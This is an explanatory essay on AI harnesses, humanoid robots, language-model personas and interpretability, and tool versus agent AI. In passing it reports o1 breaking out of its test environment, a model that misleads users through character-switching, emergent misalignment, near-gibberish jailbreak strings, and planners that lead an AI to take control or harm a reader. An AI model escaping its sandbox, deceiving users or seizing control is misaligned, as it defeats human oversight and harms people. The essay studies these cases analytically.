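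OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

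Keeping its earlier work helped Astra more than thinking longer about each move. With the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 per cent, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Its best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and uses it to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, which is a good reason to keep it. But the people who played the games to set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, and the Provider Adapter brings the model closer to their situation in this respect. The model still receives each frame as text, whereas people see a picture of the game.

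ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness where it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such tools. Burnell and colleagues' calculator problem applies here too, but Astra wrote these tools itself, which is better evidence of intelligence than using a calculator someone else supplied.

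A score that depends this much on the harness is easy to misuse. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims a score of 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16 per cent. This is a developer's claim about its own product, but it isn't absurd given Astra's results.

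### One robot for every job

Makers of humanoid robots apply the compatibility argument to the physical world. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* quotes the chief executive of Figure, an American robot company, who contrasts millions of specialised robots with a single humanoid that has "a general interface". Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech report on car factories, explains that a welding arm works best when engineers build the production line around it. But most car plants are designed for people's height, reach and walkways, and rebuilding one often costs more than the robot.

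Figure also expects a humanoid to learn directly from videos of people doing things, because it sees from roughly a person's height and has similar joints. Tesla has had workers wear cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick up objects, to train its humanoid, Optimus. A robot with wheels and a suction cup could not copy these movements as easily.

Brooks, who built the layered robots of 1991, thinks this training will fail because the videos leave out touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes two films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed, and she takes four times as long, fumbling and dropping matches even though she can see as well as before.

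He expects the companies to reply that machines learned to transcribe speech, label pictures and write from huge amounts of data, without engineers explaining each skill. He answers that engineers first had to put the data into a suitable form, which they could do because people already had technologies for recording and sending sound, pictures and writing. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

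A reader commenting under the essay makes a good objection. Sceptics once said that language models couldn't master language without access to the things words refer to, yet the models became very good at it, so perhaps robots could also make up for the missing sense of touch with enough video. Wu and colleagues' model lends this some support, since it learned to give better answers about touch without touching anything. But holding a wet glass is different from answering a question about one, because the right grip depends on how much the glass is slipping at that moment. The reader also concedes that no dataset on dexterity is nearly as large as the internet's supply of text.

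Another reader suggested that a robot could use infrared, ultrasound or other sensors instead of touch. Brooks replied that he was only arguing against the idea that ordinary cameras would be enough. This makes his claim more plausible, but also narrower. It is an objection to how some companies train their robots, and it wouldn't apply to a humanoid with good enough sensors in its hands.

Brooks's objection to walking concerns the human shape more directly. Today's full-sized humanoids use powerful motors to correct their balance and stay upright. If one falls, its legs can swing with great force. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions multiplies its mass by eight, and he calculates that it needs at least eight times the energy. A small humanoid that seems safe therefore doesn't show that a large one would be, and he advises people to stay three metres away from any full-sized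 robot that is walking.

Someone who appears to work for Agility Robotics, another humanoid maker, replied that factories already separate industrial robots from people, and that robots able to work safely without barriers were about two years away. Barriers solve the safety problem, but they weaken the compatibility argument because the robot then needs a space modified for it. Brooks has a commercial interest too, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and meets investors who would prefer humanoids.

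### What humanoids did for a living in 2026

Humanoid robots now do some paid work, mostly simple and repetitive. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure 02 robot spent 11 months loading sheet-metal parts in an area that staff had prepared for that one operation. It loaded 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Centrum.cz points out that this is evidence of endurance but not of speed compared with people, because carmakers rarely publish that comparison.

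A Chinese bearing factory is an exception. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, a humanoid there takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15 and a fixed robot arm can take as little as 10. The humanoids succeed more than 98 per cent of the time, which at their speed could still mean up to about two failures an hour. At first they couldn't hold the parts steadily, and they needed about 15,000 practice grasps. The factory has adapted 15 robots to 15 workstations. It's hard to call these robots general workers that can walk in and start, although new employees also need training.

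The same report says small and medium-sized firms might choose the slowest option because they often change what a production line makes, and a fixed arm can't adapt directly to the change. It also says humanoids are at least eight years from being ready for jobs such as fitting a car's wiring. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a test that fits Brooks's argument well, in which a robot has to separate two pieces of fabric in a garment factory. The robot distorts the cloth if it uses too much force and can't pick it up if it uses too little.

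These accounts rely mainly on figures from the companies involved, and Centrum.cz found no public evidence that a humanoid on a factory line had paid for itself. Tesla announced in October 2026 that it had begun making Optimus on a production line, but La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that the company will use this year's robots only internally, for tests and data collection. Renault, which has 11,000 conventional robots, says human dexterity is still irreplaceable, yet it plans to have 350 humanoids at work by the end of 2027.

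Most factory robots still look nothing like people. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) puts the number of industrial robots at more than five million, a record. The research institute MERICS estimates that China made about 12,800 humanoids in 2025, according to HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα*, while more than two million industrial robots were already at work there. Conventional robots had a sixty-year head start, so these totals are weak evidence of which kind will spread faster. But they do show that a factory can automate a great deal of work with robots that aren't shaped like people, if it is willing to arrange the work around those robots.

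Software is usually much easier to change than a building. An airline can add an API without closing its website, so the case for making an AI click through menus weakens as more services add APIs. Stairs will be around for much longer, which is a reason to give robots legs, but Brooks predicts that within fifteen years the robots people call humanoid will have wheels for feet, one, two or three arms, and often grippers or suction cups for hands. He also expects some to have extra eyes in their hands, or low on their bodies to watch the ground.

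## How human-like are today's language models?

Whether a system clicks through menus or sends commands doesn't determine what kind of system it is. At present it's usually a language model, and many people who talk to one come away feeling that they have met somebody. They could be only partly right, because a model can resemble a person in different ways. It might write as people write, keep up a character with a person's traits, or handle information as a brain does, and evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others.

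### From predicting text to answering it

Engineers begin with pretraining. They give the network the start of a document, such as a news article, a program or a forum thread, and adjust it until it predicts well what comes next. Good prediction takes more than grammar. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, the network needs a method of multiplication, and to continue a story, it needs some model of the people in it. In one story that Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write before it had any further training, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he has wanted the job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing such a story requires a model of what each character believes and wants. (All three work at Anthropic.)

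Engineers call the network at this stage a base model. To get answers from it, a developer puts the user's request into a text formatted like a conversation transcript. In one example, a human speaker asks for a short poem about turning pretrained models into assistants. A speaker called Assistant replies with a four-line poem that begins "A mind awakened on the web's vast sprawl". The human then says "Now write one in Spanish", and the text ends with the label for the Assistant's next turn.

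The model receives all of this as one string. The most likely continuation is a Spanish poem, so the model produces one, and the harness displays it to the user as a reply. In 2021, Askell and colleagues made a rudimentary assistant this way, by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's message.

Developers now add post-training, which adjusts the network itself to make helpful and accurate replies more likely in the Assistant's turns and harmful ones less likely. After that, even without sample conversations, a user who opens a chat usually meets the same polite, knowledgeable character, which is the model's default persona.

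### A character and its author

Early writers on AI safety mostly imagined AI as an agent, a genie or an oracle, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. An agent with the goal of stopping global warming would pursue it unsupervised. A genie would carry out one order and wait for the next, and an oracle would only answer questions. Janus, a pseudonymous writer, argued in *Simulators* (2022) that GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, was instead a simulator, and that the things it simulated might or might not have goals. If GPT writes a story about a chess champion who wants to win, it doesn't follow that GPT wants anything.

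Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argued in 2023 that role play is a useful way to think about language models. This view helps make sense of some otherwise baffling behaviour. For example, a Claude model running a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". This would be a delusion if the model believed it, but it's a fairly ordinary thing to say when playing the part of a shopkeeper.

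Marks and colleagues build on these ideas, which they do not claim are original, in what they call the persona selection model. Like Amodei, they hold that later training selects among characters a model has learned from human writing. In their account, it selects and refines one character, the Assistant. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but that it makes sense to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel.

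The proposal is more than a metaphor because it predicts that training a model to give a certain reply will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38. A person who used those names probably lived in the nineteenth century. In another, researchers trained a model on sentences saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to be Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never trained it on German replies. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations.

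### Is there an agent behind the character?

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth" (a monster from horror fiction) that has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

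An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism chooses among several characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who knows the results and lies about them. Or, whenever the Olympics came up, it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the system would mislead its users even though neither character lied.

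If the network had goals of its own, they ought to show in text where the Assistant isn't speaking, but they usually don't. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without speaker labels, it continued with the sort of code that surrounds a line of text in a programmer's notebook file, instead of writing a poem, much as a base model might.

But there are exceptions. In one test, the human speaker announces that a coin toss will decide between two tasks, a probability puzzle and a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which prefers the puzzle, continued the text with the result that selected the puzzle 88 per cent of the time and with the other result 1 per cent of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two results about equal odds.

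Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle the matter. Someone who believes in the shoggoth can say that the network has adopted preferences, while someone who favours the operating system can say that the Assistant's traits have leaked into other characters. The coin test is evidence against the idea that a finished model only predicts text neutrally. But the preferences it reveals are the Assistant's own, so it is little evidence for a hidden agent that wants something else.

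Language models could become less human-like. Neural networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't need a persona. Marks and colleagues think that much heavier post-training might produce more goal-directed behaviour without a persona, especially if companies train models on tasks no human character does, such as directly running equipment in hundreds of factories. But they hadn't noticed personas becoming less useful for explaining models' behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

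### Passing as a nineteen-year-old

A persona also made the difference in a modern version of Turing's imitation game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine simultaneously for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages.

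Every language model was instructed to convince the interrogator that it was human and was given background facts such as recent news. Some were also given the persona of a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games. The prompt instructed the model to keep most replies under five words, never to end a sentence with a full stop, and not to pretend to know much about the world. The software delayed every message by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing.

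The table shows the percentage of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human. ELIZA is a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
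| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Whether GPT-4.5 needed the persona to pass depends on the standard. Without it, interrogators were right 64 per cent of the time, which is within Turing's limit of 70 per cent, although the undergraduates among them slightly exceeded that limit. Jones and Bergen use a stricter standard, that interrogators shouldn't be able to tell the machine from the person at all. Only the two models with personas reliably met it. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person.

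Passing the test didn't require showing much intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They tended to be more accurate when they chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something. The wrong sum in Turing's sample dialogue would likewise have helped a machine seem human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness directly and intelligence only indirectly.

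They argue that the models didn't win by tricks alone, since the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This is only partly convincing. Interrogators often judged by style, and a model given a prompt full of slang could beat a real person who wrote stiffly. Some interrogators even chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. The result is still strong evidence that a model can replace a stranger in a short text conversation, and the models tested are now old. But it is not evidence about a friendship of several months, or about how the model produced its replies.

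### The Assistant's place among the characters

Researchers can also look for the persona inside the network. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters that Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 could play. For each of 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it works, and averaged them over the answers that fitted the role. They then looked for the directions along which these averages differed most between roles.

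The main direction was very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and sea monsters were towards one end, and consultants, reviewers and evaluators were towards the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end, but much nearer the middle on the other directions. Lu and colleagues defined an "Assistant axis" as the difference between the default Assistant's average and the average of all the roles.

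Pushing the activations along this axis changed who the model claimed to be. Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from. It normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but when they pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. When told it was a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, with over ten years of experience.

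The axis also affects base models, which were never trained as assistants. Two base models that Lu and colleagues pushed towards the Assistant end wrote more like therapists and consultants, and more often called themselves friendly or kind. This supports the idea that post-training builds the Assistant largely out of helpful people in human writing. But the available characters also include collectives. In Qwen and Llama, another direction ran roughly from swarms and hives to individuals such as a teenager, with the default Assistant somewhere in between. Lu and colleagues named this direction by inspecting the roles at each end, so it deserves less weight than the main one.

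The Assistant is also less stable than a person's character usually is. Lu and colleagues tested models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the users. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in philosophical conversations about AI and with users in emotional distress.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written. People also change their manner depending on who they are with, but they don't usually lose their sense of who they are because a friend is upset. The models tested were fairly small and had no reasoning training,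 and the largest commercial ones may be steadier.

### A workspace made of words

A character could be human-like even if the machinery producing it was nothing like a brain. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for similarities between the machinery of language models and the brain. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes outside awareness. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that many of these processes can read. It is then available for talking, planning and reasoning.

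People can usually put such thoughts into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that make Claude ready to say something, whether or not it then does. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the activations. The researchers measured how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, for the current piece of text and everything after it, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

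J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final(t′) is the list at the final layer, at the same position or a later one. If we multiply h_ℓ(t) by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual last step for choosing words, we get a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output. Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns behind these words the J-space.

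Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tests whether Claude uses these patterns to reason. The researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the word "spider" appeared in the J-space before Claude answered 8. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. In another test, they replaced the "France" pattern with the one for "China" in four questions, and Claude gave China's capital, language, continent and currency. So at least four separate processes used the same pattern.

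They also removed the most active J-space patterns. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its score on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This division resembles the one between deliberate and automatic thought in people. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, Claude wrote good Spanish.

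Post-training gives the Assistant a special place in this workspace. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain has gone. While the post-trained model was still reading that sentence, its J-space contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", whereas the base model's contained "pain", "now" and "feels". When the post-trained model played some other character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in its J-space at the start of its turn. These results suggest that, in Claude at least, some of the Assistant's point of view remains when another character is speaking, although Lu and colleagues' map could suggest that the Assistant is just one character among hundreds.

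Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the brain's architecture in a language model. The theory describes separate specialist processors that compete to enter the workspace, and signals that keep circulating between brain regions. They found no obviously separate processors in the model, and the sharing they observed happens in a single pass through its layers. Anthropic says the experiments don't show that Claude can feel or experience anything. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, says the experiments don't rule it out either.

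Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including two neuroscientists who helped to develop global workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the finding a landmark but want better evidence that ideas enter the workspace in the sudden, all-or-nothing way they do in people. They also note that the models' workspace seems to hold about 25 concepts at once, while most estimates for human working memory are three or four. Later analyses suggested that many of these concepts overlap, leaving only about six distinct ideas.

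Anthropic says Claude's workspace consists almost entirely of words, whereas human thoughts also include images, sounds and planned movements. This apparent difference may come from the method Gurnee and colleagues used. They searched for patterns that lead to particular words, mostly single ones, so they could easily have missed a thought in any other form.

### Mistakes that don't fit the character

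The Assistant makes some errors that are hard to imagine from a person with its knowledge. Models with advanced mathematical skills have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". Their abilities also vary widely between whole domains. GPT-5, for example, received full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories.

Small changes in wording can affect a model's answers more than they would a person's. Models sometimes give bizarre answers when someone alters a well-known riddle. Researchers with access to a model's internals have also found strings of near-gibberish that make it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. A con artist might talk a person into helping with a crime, but not by adding near-gibberish to the request.

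In one of Marks and colleagues' examples, someone asks Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model concludes in its private reasoning that this is true, but in its reply it first says the sum is incorrect, then says it is correct and apologises for the confusion.

Marks and colleagues argue that such errors don't refute the persona account. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know the real boiling point. Similarly, the network may be simulating a competent assistant but lack the ability to do it well. This is a reasonable explanation for miscounted letters, but it makes the account harder to test, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the persona while most other behaviour can be attributed to flaws in the simulation. The predictions about training are better evidence, because a researcher can make them in advance and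 see whether they fail.

Models can also be wrong about how they reached an answer. Dehaene and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lindsey and others in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it used. This seems very unlike a person doing a sum on paper, but people also give false accounts of their own thinking. In experiments on choice blindness, the experimenter secretly swaps the photograph a person chose for one they rejected, and the person then explains why they chose the rejected one.

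Models' reports are sometimes accurate. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-space before the answer, and when they replaced it with "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. So Claude may report fairly well on what is in its workspace but badly on its automatic processing, roughly as people do. Dehaene and colleagues suggest this parallel but say the evidence for it is still limited.

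### Where the likeness holds

Today's language models are most human-like in their personas, whose traits come largely from people in the training text. Thinking of a persona as a character helps to predict the effects of training. The models also behave much like people in ordinary conversation, but this likeness can fail abruptly when someone changes the format or words a question oddly. Internally, they resemble people in fewer ways. Claude has something that performs some functions of a human workspace, but the evidence comes from one company's research on its own models, with some replication by outsiders on open models.

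None of this makes a model the lasting individual described by the organisation claim. Dehaene and colleagues point out that Claude has no body and no enduring memory of past events, and that its sense of self differs from a person's. Within one conversation, it can look back at earlier text more reliably than people can hold things in working memory. But the next conversation starts without those memories unless the harness supplies them, and many instances can play the same character at once. Engineers could bring the system much closer to a single continuing agent by adding a permanent memory and a standing goal. Those would be changes to the harness, and a model's human-like manner is not evidence that anyone has made them.

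## Could AGI be a tool or a predictor instead of an agent?

Developers don't have to give a language model the permanent memory and standing goal that would make it a lasting agent. Some researchers think developers should leave them out and build general intelligence that answers questions or sets out options while people decide what to do.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described four kinds of system that developers might aim for. A tool computes and displays results without pursuing goals. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world indefinitely to pursue a broad goal.

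Suppose a city has £200 million to spend on transport and wants shorter commutes.

| System | What the city asks for | Who chooses the plan | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Journey times and costs for several bus networks | The planners | The city |
| Oracle | The plan that would shorten commutes most | The system proposes one, and the planners accept or reject it | The city |
| Genie | An average commute ten minutes shorter | The system | The system, which then stops |
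| Sovereign | A city that is easy to get around | The system, which also chooses what to work on next | The system, indefinitely |

The genie might order buses, retime the traffic lights and change the drivers' shifts, and it would stop once the average commute was ten minutes shorter. The sovereign would still be working years later, and might have started closing car parks by then. Bostrom thought that oracles, genies and sovereigns differ more in how people would try to control them than in what people could eventually achieve with them. If the city always follows the oracle's advice, the bus network may end up the same as it would have under the genie.

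### Choosing which plans to show

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the research group now called MIRI. He complained that its researchers neglected the difference between an agent and what he called a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route that the driver is free to ignore.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two versions of one procedure. Both begin by calculating which action, given the available data, would most increase some quantity, such as the number of minutes saved. An agent then performs that action. A tool instead reports the calculation, including the action's likely effects and other actions that scored well, so the user can review it before acting.

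Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied a few weeks later that the calculation already contains the dangerous step. Google Maps can use a simple scoring rule because a driver knows what a good route looks like. A general planner has to search a far larger space. If a city can make or skip each of 60 possible changes, there are more than a billion billion combinations. The system has to discard nearly all of them before anyone sees a list, using a score that may leave out something people care about. A plan might shorten the average commute by raising rents until everyone with a long commute moves away. Planners would probably notice that, but they might miss a subtler flaw in a plan with ten thousand parts.

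Yudkowsky is right that a human veto doesn't make a bad scoring rule good. The veto still helps, because a city can drop a plan more easily before construction starts than halfway through. It helps more when people can check an answer more easily than they could have found it. A mathematician can often check a proof she would never have thought of, but nobody can quickly check a twenty-year transport plan.

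A tool's wording can be dangerous too. In the online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one participant imagines an AI that must eliminate a patient's disease by writing a report. It chooses a report so frightening that the patient will kill himself, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Another participant replies that this AI is still designed as an agent, because a tool would work out its answer separately from how to present it and so wouldn't choose words for their effect on the reader. This separation is a useful rule for designers, but it doesn't help if the criterion for scoring the answer itself is bad.

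*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a planner could lead to an agent. A good plan makes the best use of the user's money, energy and influence, and the AI is one of the user's most useful resources. So a city's best transport plan may be to let the AI run the buses. Despite the paper's title, this argument doesn't require the planner to want anything. The city could reject such a plan or exclude plans like it from the search, but it would have a good reason to agree.

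### Would anyone choose the tool?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that tool AIs across the industry will be "less intelligent, efficient, and economically valuable" than agents.

The economic argument for agents over tools is that human approval adds delay and labour costs. If a city has 1,000 junctions and could usefully retime each one every minute, a tool would produce 60,000 recommendations an hour for people to approve. A rival city that let its system change the lights directly would have better traffic and lower wage costs.

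Gwern also thinks that learning well depends on choosing actions. A student learns faster if she can practise the kinds of exercise she gets wrong, spend longer on the hard ones and do an experiment when the textbook doesn't help. Similarly, an AI that chooses its own data and decides how to use its computation should learn more than one that is given a fixed dataset. On this view, a company that removes its system's ability to act also makes the system less intelligent.

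But choosing what to compute is very different from acting on the outside world. A program that tries out settings for a neural network and keeps the best ones is taking actions in Gwern's sense, but those actions affect nothing outside the computer. His argument shows that a good learner needs to make some choices, but it doesn't settle whether the learner needs goals in the wider world.

Gwern was right that companies would sell agents. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser for customers, and a month later Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits and runs software. In June 2025, TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported that OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents to create virtual employees. By 2026, companies were competing for high scores on *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of long desktop tasks.

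The same has happened in science. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes "AI Scientists" connected to automated laboratories, which propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and repeat the cycle. ARIA says the work is at an early stage, but the attraction is that nobody has to feed each result back into the computer.

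Most of these products are closer to genies than to sovereigns. A customer assigns a job, and the system does it and stops, much like the smart employee in Amodei's definition. Competition has clearly rewarded systems that act, but it is much less clear that customers want systems that decide for themselves what to do next.

The evidence on intelligence is mixed. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for sequences of actions that solve problems with checkable answers. TIME credits this approach with raising scores on a test of real software engineering problems from 2 per cent at the start of 2024 to 71.7 per cent that December. Models and harnesses also changed during the year, so we can't attribute the whole gain to training models as agents. OpenAI's Deep Research, from February 2025, fits Gwern's argument well. The user asks a question and gets a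 report, as from an oracle, but the system chooses which web pages to read.

On the other hand, language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining on text that developers collected in advance. Commercial agents are largely predictors that engineers later trained and equipped to act. This supports Gwern's claim that people would turn tools into agents, but it counts against his claim that a system has to be an agent to become intelligent.

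Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the change isn't entirely under developers' control. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as companies train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. This is good evidence that a model can take initiative nobody asked for, but weaker evidence of a lasting goal, since o1 was still trying to complete its assigned task.

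### Is "agent" the wrong word?

AI products sold as agents may not fully be agents. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, reserve full agency for "agential" systems, which produce and maintain themselves, and think only living things currently qualify. They use "agentic" for AI products that give an impression of agency, which they call a facade. In their view, language models have no long-term plans or goals apart from their prompts, and words like "belief" and "goal" only loosely describe operations on large arrays of numbers.

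Gardner and Baulin make a good case that researchers use "agent" inconsistently. Some formal definitions include thermostats, and possibly soap bubbles. They also worry that human-like vocabulary leads researchers to try to build vague mental states when engineers could be improving the mathematics.

The argument from arrays of numbers would also rule out goals in people, because a brain is a network of cells exchanging signals. Yet we can still correctly say that somebody wants lunch. Describing a system in terms of goals is justified if it helps to predict what the system will do. If a user tells a coding system to make a program pass its tests, we can predict its next actions far better by saying that it is trying to pass the tests than by listing its matrix multiplications, even though the goal came from a prompt.

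Their technical example also supports a narrower conclusion than the one in their title, namely that an agent can be more efficient when it is designed without human concepts such as belief and preference. They compare active inference, which describes agents as acting to minimise surprise and gives them explicit beliefs and preferences, with forms of reinforcement learning that learn more directly what to do. The second approach can take less computation. But a system trained by reinforcement learning still chooses actions over time to obtain rewards, so it is an agent in the ordinary AI sense.

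Gardner and Baulin also analysed the research literature and found a persistent gap between critics of the agent idea and people who build systems. This shows that researchers disagree, but it can't show which approach would produce better AI. Their alternatives include models of the world that a system can calculate with directly, and computation that exploits the physical properties of materials. Both are reasonable to investigate, and the paper argues more convincingly for keeping research broad than for the view that the agent idea has held it back.

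### Explaining the world without wanting anything from it

The most developed proposal for general intelligence without agency is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), and claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear. Their design keeps the intelligence, aims to remove the goals, and limits the system's actions to reporting probabilities.

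Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Both follow Bayesian statistics, a method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The world model weights each theory by its simplicity and by how well it predicts what has already happened:

weight of theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

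As in Legg and Hutter's measure, each extra bit halves the starting weight. The inference machine then averages the theories' predictions, giving more say to those with more weight:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

In a hypothetical city, bus ridership has fallen, and planners ask the system whether ridership will recover when some roadworks end. The system has two theories.

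| Theory | Length | Chance of the data if true | Share of weight | Chance of recovery if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher fares drove passengers away | 10 bits | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Higher fares and roadworks both did | 12 bits | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The second theory starts with a quarter of the first one's weight but explains the data six times as well, so the final weights are 0.4 for the first theory and 0.6 for the second. The averaged prediction is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 52 per cent. An ordinary neural network might use the second theory alone and output 80 per cent. A real system would have far too many theories to average this way, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the average.

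Unlike a language model, the system has to learn from human writing without picking up the writers' characters and motives. It would treat the text as evidence about the people who wrote it. If a councillor writes that a new tram will pay for itself, the dataset records that the councillor said so. The claim that the tram will pay for itself is a separate statement, and the system estimates its probability from everything else it knows. It might attribute the councillor's claim to good financial research or to an approaching election.

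### Why it might have no goals

Bengio and colleagues count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when nothing in the evidence favours either. A chess program prefers winning, but a program that only estimates who will win need not prefer either result. They give several reasons why their proposed Scientist AI should stay like the second program.

The system is trained on a fixed dataset and scored only on how well it explains that dataset, so nothing it causes in the world can raise its score. Each question also has one correct probability given the data and the starting weights, so a fully trained system could not choose a more convenient answer. (A question that assumes something impossible has no correct probability, and the system should refuse it.) The system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next.

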